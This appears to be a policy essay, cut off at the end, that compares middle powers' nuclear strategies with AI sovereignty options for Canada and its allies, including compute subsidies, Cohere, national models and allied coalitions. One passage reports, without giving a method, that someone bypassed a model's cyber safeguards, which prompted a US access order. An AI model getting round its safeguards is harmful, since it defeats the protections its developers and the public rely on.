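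India blocked the final text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, so Australia took it directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty has still not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other required countries have not ratified it. Its monitoring network works anyway, and stations around the world detected North Korea's first test in 2006, even though the explosion was small. Sweden and its partners helped create a lasting way to verify a test ban, but they could not make the superpowers accept the ban as a legal obligation.

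### The 2008 waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. This gave small countries unusual formal power when the United States asked for an exemption for India. President George W. Bush had promised India civil nuclear trade in 2005, but the group's 1992 rule on full-scope safeguards prohibited most of that trade.

When the 45 members met in Vienna in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland resisted the American draft. They wanted an end to trade if India tested again, a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews of its conduct. Canada did not join them, although it had first proposed the rule they were defending and had cut India off in 1974.

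The meeting ended without agreement. Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, lobbied the reluctant governments directly, and the members met again in early September. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly reaffirmed India's voluntary moratorium on testing. The last holdouts agreed the next day. The final waiver referred to India's promises and allowed members to consult if something went wrong, but it did not automatically end trade if India tested again.

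Any of the six could have held out, as France had over full-scope safeguards in 1975. But France was a major exporter whose cooperation the United States needed, while most of the six had little nuclear trade and valued American goodwill on other matters. A veto might not have lasted long, because the guidelines were voluntary and Russia had already supplied fuel to an Indian power station over the objections of most members. France and Russia were both eager to sell India reactors, so they would have supported an American decision to go ahead regardless.

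The resistance did lead India to make a public statement on testing that other governments could later quote. In 2011 the group also adopted a rule that members should sell enrichment and reprocessing technology, the most sensitive exports, only to countries in the NPT. The rule excluded India. The six had asked for a similar restriction in 2008, and by 2011 the United States also supported it.

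## How dependent are middle powers on foreign AI, and what are they building?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

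The stated reason was cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic offered it only to selected customers. Fable 5 is a version for general use, with safeguards meant to block such use. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration feared the models could reach intelligence services in countries like China and Russia and help in cyberattacks. Anthropic understood from officials that someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could also find.

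Some observers suspected another motive. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms (Kahn, 2026). Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order that cut off foreign customers was an attack on Anthropic in particular or "extreme national-security hawkery".

Two days later, in Ireland on his way to a G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody for the order but said that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He wanted countries to build their own systems and diversify their suppliers. The Commerce Department finished a review and lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude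 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), 18 days after they took effect.

The order showed that the US government can cut off allied countries' access to an American model within hours. It made no exception for allies, much as the McMahon Act made none for Britain in 1946. Domestic data centres would not have preserved access, because Anthropic had not released the weights of either model. Even a Canadian company with its own chips could not have run Fable 5 and would have had to use a different model.

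The harm a long cut-off would do is still unknown. Few businesses could have come to depend on models that were three days old, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models stayed available. The United States also did not ask any foreign government for a concession, so the episode is weak evidence that it would use access to AI for coercion.

The quick reversal is not very reassuring, though. The order also shut out American users, so an American company and its American customers had a strong reason to get it lifted. An order against a single country might last longer, because it would cost AI companies much less and be easier to obey, since they already block users by location.

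### Who owns the compute and who makes the chips

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15% in China, leaving roughly a tenth for all other countries. These shares are approximate, because Epoch's data covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. They also overstate how much computing power the middle powers control, because they count machines by location, and American companies own many of the data centres in Europe and Canada.

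The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors used for AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, mainly in Taiwan. A middle power that wants these chips therefore depends on American export law and on factories within range of Chinese missiles.

Canada's dependence on foreign AI is typical of middle powers. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government published in June 2026, acknowledges that foreign companies own and control most of the country's AI data centres and cloud services, and that almost all AI processors are made abroad. It forecasts that commercial users in Canada will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, measured by the electricity data centres can draw. Boston Consulting Group estimates that Canada has about 300 megawatts of AI data centre capacity now, so capacity would have to grow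 about eighteenfold in four years. The government expects large foreign cloud companies to supply much of this and says it still welcomes them.

### Canada's programmes since 2024

On 5 December 2024 the government announced the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, a plan to spend C$2 billion from that year's budget. Its main parts are up to C$700 million to support new Canadian data centres, up to C$705 million for a public supercomputer, and up to C$300 million for the AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing time (Government of Canada, 2025).

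C$2 billion is about US$1.4 billion, or roughly a five-hundredth of the capital spending Brookings expects from five American technology companies in 2026. Canada cannot match that spending. At most, it can secure enough compute for the uses it considers critical, and its strategy is easier to defend if that is the goal.

Progress has still been slow. The government did not open applications to build the supercomputer until April 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026), and it now promises the machine by 2031. In December 2024, ministers had also offered C$15 billion in loans and equity for data centres backed by Canadian pension funds, hoping to generate C$45 billion of projects. The Logic reports that this much larger scheme never launched and that Carney's first budget did not revive it.

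On 15 January 2026, Carney's government tried a less expensive approach. It invited companies to propose sovereign data centres of more than 100 megawatts, and offered the chosen ones a memorandum of understanding to explore government support. *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), by the law firm Torys, warned investors that the announcement gave few details about how a memorandum would lead to support.

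The national strategy, "AI for All", followed on 4 June. It includes more than C$2 billion of spending, some of it already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). Another C$700 million goes to the Compute Access Fund, and C$500 million to a growth fund that can buy shares in Canadian technology companies. The strategy also gives the first results of the January call. Companies had proposed 850 megawatts by 2030, with room to grow to 2.3 gigawatts, but the partnerships were not yet final.

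Ministers wrote in the strategy that no foreign government should be able to cut off the platforms that Canada's infrastructure relies on. Eight days later, the American order cut off Fable 5. Under what the government calls a "build-partner-buy" approach, Canada will build key capabilities at home where it can and otherwise share them with allies or buy them on the market, rather than aim for self-sufficiency.

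#### The 500-megawatt pledge

In the budget of 5 November 2026, Canada's government promised to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of sovereign compute, more than all the AI capacity the country has today. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026) explains the problem the pledge is meant to solve. Data centre developers need large purchase commitments before they can borrow the money to build. Demand is so high that they can choose their customers, and they prefer established foreign companies with good credit to young Canadian ones. The Canadian companies therefore cannot get compute, and without it they struggle to become customers that developers want.

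The government plans to use its own credit instead. An offtake agreement would commit it in advance to buying some of a data centre's output, while a backstop would require it to pay only if the expected customers did not. Officials have not settled the details, but they seem likely to pool the demand of many small companies and guarantee the total.

Guarantees let Ottawa promise far more compute than it could afford to build. The telecommunications company Bell has announced a C$50 billion programme around a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. If most of that money goes into the data centre, 500 megawatts would cost around C$20 billion at the same rate. The guarantees will cost Ottawa little if Canadian companies use the compute, but a lot if they don't. Canada lost money this way on the heavy-water plants it built in Cape Breton for reactor orders that never came.

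Sean Mullin, who helped design the 2024 strategy, thinks the target is reasonable but says 500 megawatts may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. The pledged capacity will therefore be much less useful if it takes as long to build as the supercomputer.

#### Cohere and the alliance with Germany

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, is the Canadian company closest to offering an alternative to American models. It sells language models to businesses and governments, many of which want to keep sensitive data under their own control. On 29 October 2026, Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in the company.

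Canada is investing in Cohere on the condition that the company create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure there, and keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026). The government will pay in stages and check progress against these commitments.

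That gives Canada some leverage until the last payment, but little afterwards. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) puts the funding round, which includes Canada's investment, at up to C$7 billion and Cohere's valuation at C$35.7 billion. Canada's full contribution would buy about 4.5% of the company. Ottawa kept the reactor design when it sold its CANDU business in 2011, but the published conditions for the Cohere investment give it no claim on the models' weights. To keep the weights available, it will therefore rely on ordinary company law and its power to block foreign takeovers.

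Foreign investors are important to Cohere as well. The Schwarz Group, a German retailer, leads the funding round, and Nvidia both invests in Cohere and supplies the chips that such companies need. In September Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The deal is reportedly worth US$20 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

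The merger fits the two governments' policy. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, fund joint research and agree on how to evaluate models. Canada wants more countries to join. It is unclear what the members would owe one another in a crisis, which is the most important question for anyone worried about a cut-off. For example, if Germany needed all of Cohere's European compute for itself, nothing in the announced aims would give Canadian users a share.

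The government overstates Cohere's position when it describes the company as operating "at the frontier of AI". In its announcement, it says the money will allow Cohere to develop "far more advanced models". Cohere is also small beside its American rivals. It is worth about US$25.5 billion including the new investment, less than a thirtieth of the US$965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic earlier in the year. Many of Cohere's customers may not need the best model in the world. A bank that wants to search its own files securely, for example, probably doesn't. But a company that had planned to use Fable 5 to find flaws in its software would have given up a lot of capability by switching to Cohere in June.

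### Two data centres under the November 2026 definition

For two years the Canadian government subsidised sovereign compute without defining precisely who could supply it. New rules announced on 26 November 2026 define this for one programme, the Compute Access Fund. According to *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* (McIntyre, 2026), a sovereign provider must be incorporated and registered in Canada, be owned and operated by Canadians, have its governance and decision-making authority in the country, and process and store its data there.

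The fund now pays up to 80% of a customer's bill at a Canadian-owned data centre and up to 50% at one that an American cloud company owns through a Canadian subsidiary, even if both are in Toronto and use Nvidia chips. Under the original rules, the customer could recover 67% at either, provided the machines and data stayed in Canada.

Under these rates, a Canadian-owned centre can charge up to two and a half times as much as an American-owned one without costing the customer more. Suppose a start-up needs computing time that the American-owned centre sells for C$1 million. The start-up pays C$500,000 and the government pays the rest. At the Canadian-owned centre the start-up pays only a fifth of the bill, so it would still pay C$500,000 if the bill were C$2.5 million. The government would then pay C$2 million instead of C$500,000. Competition between Canadian providers should keep the actual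 premium lower, but the new rates show how much Ottawa is prepared to pay for Canadian ownership.

That money buys protection against some foreign controls and not others.

| Foreign control | Canadian-owned centre | American-owned centre |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of new chips | US export law applies | US export law applies |
| An order to stop serving a customer | No American parent to receive it | Washington can order the parent to comply |
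| A US court's demand for data | Possible if the owner has sufficient links to the United States | Possible through the parent |
| Access to closed American models | The developer can withdraw it | The developer can withdraw it |

The ownership test matters most for an order like the one in June. If Washington told the American cloud company to stop serving Canadians, its head office would probably have to obey, and could shut off customers remotely even though the building is in Toronto. The Canadian-owned centre has no head office in the United States, so its chips would keep working, and customers could still run Cohere's models or any open-weight model they had already downloaded.

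Washington could still put pressure on the Canadian owner by refusing it the next generation of Nvidia chips. A refusal would delay the next data centre without stopping the existing one, just as refusing to supply American heavy water in the 1950s would have delayed new reactors without stopping those already running. But unlike heavy water, the chips in the existing data centre would become obsolete.

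Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, finds that the definition does less for data sovereignty than for technological or operational sovereignty. *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026) takes these three categories from a briefing note by Shared Services Canada, the federal computing agency. The new rules should reduce dependence on foreign vendors, although Geist considers reliance on foreign chips, software and models largely unavoidable. The requirement for Canadian decision-making authority should limit foreign interference in how a service runs, but the rules do not define that authority.

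His main criticism concerns the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets US courts order companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The law applies to any company, whoever owns it, that has enough links to the United States and has possession, custody or control of the records. A Canadian-owned provider with an American branch might therefore have to hand over data stored in Toronto. Canada's Treasury Board accepts this in its guidance, and considers government data fully under Canadian legal control only if the government runs the service itself or the provider operates entirely under Canadian jurisdiction. The compute fund's definition requires neither of these conditions.

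The government's case is mostly about industry. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, says steering companies towards Canadian providers creates "the demand that supports investment" in Canadian-run infrastructure, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (2026). His department stresses that the definition applies only to this subsidy. Its spokesperson, Leela Polushin, said the general principle is for Canada to keep control over capabilities and decisions critical to its national interests. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that wants similar rules for federal contracts, called the definition the clearest so far.

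Geist is right that customers should not mistake the label for protection from American courts. A hospital choosing where to keep patient records should ask a provider about its American operations as well as its shareholders. The government could add American operations to its test, but this might exclude the companies it most wants to encourage, Canadian ones large enough to have expanded into the United States.

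His criticism matters less for a company worried about losing service, because a court order for data doesn't shut down the machines. Canadian ownership offers that company real protection, and the chips are the bigger remaining weakness.

The fund is still small. *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies by late November, although it now has C$1 billion in total. It is open to companies with fewer than 500 employees, and the first new round is for health and life sciences. Hospitals, banks and government departments would suffer most from a cut-off, but they will mostly have to pay any premium for sovereign compute themselves.

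### National models in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

Other middle powers have put more of their effort into models. France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates have all produced their own, but they trained them largely on American chips, and none of these models has matched those at the frontier.

France has the strongest private company, Mistral, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. It publishes the weights of many of its models. Mistral trained Large 3, its leading model at the end of 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia processors, while the American company xAI had around 200,000 at a single site that year. Mistral trails American developers, and also Chinese ones, which make the best open-weight models. Like Cohere, it has needed foreign capital. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print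 the most advanced chips, became its largest shareholder in September 2025.

South Korea has made independence a formal condition of public support. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five groups to develop national models, planning to eliminate some of them at regular reviews. It set a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models, accepting a small gap in return for domestic control. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the internet company Naver's cloud business, one of the favourites, because its model used an image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba. The dispute with Westinghouse had given Korean officials good reason to be strict about borrowed technology. Unlike Westinghouse, however, Alibaba had published its component for others to use and could not easily have demanded fees or closed off markets later.

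Switzerland chose openness over performance. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, its code and details of its training data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six calculations for each parameter and token:

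6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

California law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations, about sixteen times as many as Apertus used. Apertus performed roughly as well as open-weight models that Meta had released the year before, so it was well behind the best models when it appeared. It is still useful to researchers and public bodies that need to know what went into a model, and no foreign supplier can withdraw it.

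The United Arab Emirates has more money and electricity to spare than most middle powers, and has spent heavily on models and data centres. Its Falcon 180B was among the most capable open-weight models when a state research institute released it in 2023, but American and Chinese models soon overtook it. In September 2025 a state university in Abu Dhabi presented K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A new version in January 2026 used a base model the university had trained itself.

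The United Arab Emirates' data centres depend more directly on Washington. The Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, with more than three times Canada's present AI capacity. G42 needs American export licences for the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors, subject to security and reporting requirements. American companies will run much of the computing capacity on Emirati territory, under conditions the American government sets.

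## Which nuclear strategy, if any, could work for AI?

Governments that want more independence than the United Arab Emirates accepted have four main strategies, each with a nuclear precedent. A country can build its own frontier model, as Canada built its own reactor, or share the cost with allies, as Urenco's three founders did with uranium enrichment. It can keep the ability to build a model without building one, much as Japan does with nuclear weapons. Or it can control something that American developers need, as Canada tried to do with uranium. Some analysts would prioritize using foreign AI well over all four. Similarly, Sweden did better with American enriched uranium than with its own heavy-water reactors.

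### How a model differs from a reactor

AECL switched to a pressure-tube reactor design in 1957, and reactors of that type still supply about 13% of Canada's electricity. A country can pay to develop such a design once and use it for decades. Frontier AI models become outdated much faster. In *The Moonshot*, an essay on what it would take to build a frontier lab outside the United States, Leicht (2026) expects that reaching the frontier would help a newcomer for only about three months. A government that reached the frontier would have to keep spending to stay there.

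Stockpiling would work less well for chips than for uranium, which does not deteriorate in storage. Brookings suggests that middle powers jointly buy and store advanced chips, but after ten years those chips would be nearly useless for competing with new ones. A reserve could probably cover a short embargo or give a country time to negotiate.

Canada also had its own uranium mine and refinery before it had a reactor. No middle power can make advanced AI chips entirely at home, because the work is split among several countries. The closest equivalent to heavy water would be a way of training models that needed far fewer chips. Some labs, including LawZero in Montreal, are looking for new methods, but Leicht considers these efforts long shots and thinks a developer with more chips would probably find any breakthrough first. Even if a Canadian lab found one first, the advantage might not last.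 Heavy water was worth more to Canada than to the United States, which already had enrichment plants, but a more efficient training method would be most useful to the companies with the most chips.

The third difference is that governments financed most early nuclear development, often for their armed forces, while private companies lead AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was US$286 billion in the United States and US$4.3 billion in Canada, according to Stanford University figures reported in *Canada's place at the AI frontier* (Forster, 2026). American developers can also use revenue from one model to develop the next, while a new government lab would start without customers.

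Private ownership of AI companies gives foreign buyers one advantage that Britain lacked in 1946. These companies lose sales when Washington cuts off a country, so they have a reason to object. No American company lost a large British market when Congress passed the McMahon Act.

### Building alone

The great attraction of a national model is that no partner can veto it or leave. Canada also has a scientific base to build on, as it did at Chalk River in 1945. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton did much of the research behind modern AI.

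China's progress suggests that money matters less than the investment figures imply. Private AI investment there was US$12.4 billion in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American total, yet Stanford, quoted by Forster, found that the performance gap between the two countries' models "has effectively closed".

But China is a poor guide for Canada. Brookings notes that its figure leaves out much state-directed funding. China also has a huge home market and its own chipmakers. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the Canadian prime minister, told Forster that China and the United States are "in a league of their own" and that Canada and France might belong in the next tier.

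CANDU worked because Canadian engineers designed a reactor that did not need enriched uranium, which they could not get. A Canadian frontier lab would have no similar way to do without Nvidia's chips, and it would cost too much. Based on Leicht's estimate for an allied project, a single year would cost about C$180 billion, while officials estimate the whole plan for up to ten new reactors at more than C$100 billion. Canada can afford to build smaller models alone, as Switzerland has done, but not to keep a model at the frontier.

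### Pooling a frontier model among allies

Leicht's argument for pooling assumes that the best models will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States will be too unpredictable to rely on. If both are true, any country without a frontier model is at the mercy of those that have one, and only a coalition could afford to build another.

His coalition would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but expects them to prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The members would set up a lab run like a private company, with well-paid founders free to make technical decisions. Each government would appoint a "czar" to help politicians and engineers understand each other. Members would commit their money at the start and could not withdraw it. In return, they would own the lab, as European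 governments once owned much of the aircraft maker Airbus.

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as electricity subsidies | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies and teams | 25 |
| Renting computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
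| Electricity supply and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | about 500 |

Leicht says his chip and data centre figures might be "off by a lot" but thinks they are the right order of magnitude. The data centres would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, nearly twenty times Canada's current AI capacity.

#### The cost compared

The pooled project would cost US$500 billion over four years, or US$125 billion a year. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* provides C$2 billion over five years, or about US$280 million a year at the exchange rate in MLex's *Canadian federal government outlines CAD $2 billion in AI spending*. The project's annual cost would be about 450 times Canada's annual compute budget.

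Canada would pay only part of that. But even a tenth, roughly Canada's share of the three founding members' combined economies, would be about 45 times Canada's compute budget. The Logic reports that the government may use its new C$25 billion sovereign wealth fund to back AI companies, but the entire fund would cover the project's full cost for about seven weeks.

The sum looks more manageable when compared with American spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five American technology companies could spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The coalition would spend 15% of that total, or about three-quarters as much as the average company. Leicht thinks this could be enough because the lab would not have to serve billions of users while catching up.

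Delay also raises the price. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes research on AI, Leicht said waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, because chips would be harder to buy, American labs would be further ahead and Washington would be more alert. So by his estimate, the project now costs nearly $600 billion.

#### American retaliation

Leicht expects the United States to resist. It could punish members in areas unrelated to AI, by imposing tariffs or cutting intelligence cooperation, or offer one of them a generous deal to leave. It could also block their supply of chips. American developers might refuse to sell them coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and already do much of the work inside a leading lab. Brookings adds that Washington might attach conditions to cloud contracts.

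Leicht's defence is a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped chip sales, the coalition would hold back chipmaking machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Nvidia needs these supplies and has influence with the administration, so Leicht hopes it would argue for continuing the sales. He also suspects that American officials would not take the project seriously enough to stop it early.

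The United States has used this kind of pressure before, when it tied reactor loans to South Korea's plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Urenco survived an American threat to end nuclear exchanges with Britain, but its founders already had their own centrifuges. Leicht's coalition would need American chips from the start.

#### Would the Urenco model work?

Urenco's founders began with pilot plants and added capacity as orders came in. Leicht thinks a frontier lab cannot grow this way, because a small one would fall permanently behind. The Treaty of Almelo requires the governments to agree unanimously on exports and where to put major plants. A company that sells the same product for decades can tolerate this, but a lab that releases a model every few months could not wait for every government to agree. Leicht would therefore let the lab's leaders make their own decisions, but governments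 that had spent $500 billion would probably interfere.

Leicht wants to hire researchers from American labs partly for the techniques they know, which he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". An American developer could later claim that the coalition's model contained its technology, as Westinghouse did with South Korea's reactors. The coalition might still be able to use the model at home, but a legal dispute could keep it out of foreign markets.

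Current cooperation is much more modest. In October 2026 Canada and the European Union launched a broad partnership (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). Canada will also join Europe's supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). Brookings reports that the European Commission has opened a tender for up to seven large AI data centres. It would provide up to €10 billion of public money and aims to raise at least €20 billion from investors. The combined €30 billion would fund Leicht's project for less than four months.

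Leicht himself thinks the project will probably not happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no clear buyers, and the price would rise before they agreed on it. He would first try to make the allies useful to the United States, and would support the project only if that failed and governments truly wanted to build. He is probably right to be sceptical, because Urenco's founders had working technology and could expect utilities to need enriched fuel for decades, while Leicht's coalition would start without a competitive model or a market.

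### Keeping "AI latency"

Guy Ward-Jackson of the Tony Blair Institute and Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed a cheaper option in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026), a month before the American order of June. They argue that Europe needs to be able to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, but does not need a frontier model. They call this ability AI latency, after the nuclear latency of countries like Japan.

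Its best feature is that the investment is useful even if the crisis never comes. Engineers who adapt models for an emergency can also adapt them for hospitals and factories. By contrast, Ward-Jackson and McBride cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years.

They would begin with countries that already have some national capability, such as Mistral in France, and ask them to build five things:

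1. A permanent programme to adapt open-weight models and distil them, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Singapore's SEA-LION, built partly on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, is their example.
2. Shared computing power and high-quality datasets on the members' own territory.
3. People who know every stage of building a model, from preparing data to safety testing.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practise switching between suppliers.
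5. An agreed trigger for turning this capacity into a full emergency effort.

#### The trigger

Ward-Jackson and McBride want an AI equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They fear that without a threshold agreed in advance, governments would still be arguing as they lost access to AI. Sudden export restrictions or the loss of AI services in critical sectors could meet that threshold.

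The June order shows how hard such a rule would be to write. The order lasted only 18 days, so governments that reacted at once would have spent money on an emergency that ended before they could train anything. If they had waited and the order had stayed in force, they would have lost time. A rule with two triggers might work better. Under it, governments would switch immediately to models they already had, and would start training a new one only after a fixed period without access.

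A government can also put off the decision until it no longer has the option, as Sweden did while cheap American fuel undercut the reactors it would have needed for a bomb. Cheap American models could similarly undercut domestic AI skills. Ward-Jackson and McBride's fourth element partly addresses this, because regular government orders would give domestic engineers work.

#### Could a country build a "good enough" model in a crisis?

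Ward-Jackson and McBride assert that it could but do not test the claim. A rough calculation suggests that an embargo on new chips would not by itself prevent it. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶ training operations. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation does very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, so for 10,000 of them:

10²⁶ operations ÷ (10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

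At Leicht's prices, 10,000 chips in a secure data centre would cost a little under US$1 billion, or about C$1.4 billion. Canada could afford that. The C$705 million it has set aside for a public supercomputer would buy about half as many chips, which would take seven or eight months to do the same training run. But the supercomputer may not be ready until 2031, and American companies own many of the chips already in Canada. Before the crisis, the government would need to secure either its own chips or a legal right to use other people's.

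Leicht also warns that developers use far more computing power on experiments, on running their own coding agents and on later training than on the final training run itself. A crisis team could avoid most of the experiments by starting from an open-weight model it had already downloaded. It would then have a useful model within weeks, though probably one only a little better than the model it started from.

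Losing coding agents could be a bigger problem than losing new chips. A team that had always worked with American agents would be much slower without them, just when it needed to hurry. In his interview, Leicht considers using Chinese open-weight agents instead and expects that to make catching up even harder. A latency programme should therefore do at least some of its peacetime work with agents it can run on its own machines. That would make it less productive in normal times, which Ward-Jackson and McBride do not account for.

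Distillation may also get harder. It requires querying a stronger model, so there would be less to copy if the United States restricted the best ones. Leicht uses this point against "fast followers", developers that aim to stay a few months behind the frontier. He argues that a slightly worse model will not protect anybody if the United States restricts the best ones, and that countries can buy American models if it does not.

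That argument leaves out limited cut-offs, which might last only a month or cover only some models. A fallback would then be valuable, though how valuable depends on the task. A model that translates documents or searches a hospital's files stays useful however good other countries' models become. In cyber defence, how good a model must be depends on what attackers have, so one that was good enough last year may not be this year. Leicht accepts that models behind the frontier are worth having for tasks that don't need frontier capability, so the disagreement is partly about how many such tasks there are.

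Japan's nuclear latency loses little value over time, because a simple atomic bomb would be about as destructive now as in 1945 and plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. AI latency has to be renewed constantly, with new chips and new models to adapt. It is also less likely to deter anyone. The United States would worry about a Japanese bomb, but it would have little reason to fear a second-rate European model. AI latency would help mainly by making a cut-off from foreign AI less painful, and so less useful as a threat.

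### Holding a bottleneck

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends that middle powers leave building the models to others. He expects cheap AI to make whatever remains scarce more valuable, and wants middle powers to control some of it. Examples include inputs to AI, such as chipmaking machines, and the factories, robots and industrial data that turn AI's output into products. A country that did this would have a stronger economy even if AI disappointed. Governments could also sell the policy to voters as support for existing industries.

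Canada's nuclear exports gave it leverage when buyers had few alternatives, continued to need what it sold, and faced the same demands from other sellers. Lithography easily meets the first two conditions. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and chipmakers need new ones each time they expand.

Yet ASML has given the Netherlands very little leverage. *The Future's Not Set*, Ward-Jackson's reply to Leicht's essay, concludes that ASML mostly brought the country more American pressure over export controls, because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade. Brookings notes that American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, a legal claim much like the one Westinghouse made on Korean reactors.

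Memory has similar limits. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep AI processors working. But Micron, an American company, also makes it, and South Korea still relies on American military protection, as it did when it gave up the French plant.

Energy is the bottleneck that matters most to Canada. Chatham House thinks it could be the main limit on AI by 2030, even for the United States, and that it may offer middle powers their greatest leverage. Canada has fairly cheap, clean electricity and a climate that makes cooling easier. But many countries can supply electricity, as with uranium, and an American company that disliked Canada's terms could build in Norway, the Gulf or Texas.

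Canada would have more leverage once the data centre was built, because the facility would stay in Alberta and need power every day. By contrast, Canada had less leverage over India after it delivered the CIRUS reactor, because the reactor was then in India. However, few companies would build in Alberta if they expected the government to exploit its leverage.

#### Pooling bottlenecks, and Pax Silica

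Since no single bottleneck seems strong enough, Ward-Jackson proposes combining them. A coalition would use Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy to bargain for access to American frontier models. If the coalition failed, it would have lost far less than $500 billion. If it held together but Washington still refused, the members could use the same organisation to build Leicht's lab.

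The coalition is a better first step than the lab, but it would have to withstand the same American pressure. The United States would make offers to a country with a valuable bottleneck, like the missile help that France wanted more than its reprocessing sale.

The United States has already organised many of the same countries through Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for minerals, chips, computing and models. It had 24 signatories by September 2026, including Japan and South Korea. The European Union joined in late June, after initial opposition from France.

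Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. The letter tells governments that signing is a commitment, and that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

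Brookings recommends that middle powers work inside Pax Silica where interests align and build separate capacity where they don't. It also opposes threatening to withhold supplies, arguing that this would provoke the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Canada's uranium embargo supports that caution, because it gave buyers a reason to look for other suppliers.

#### Compute-for-access deals

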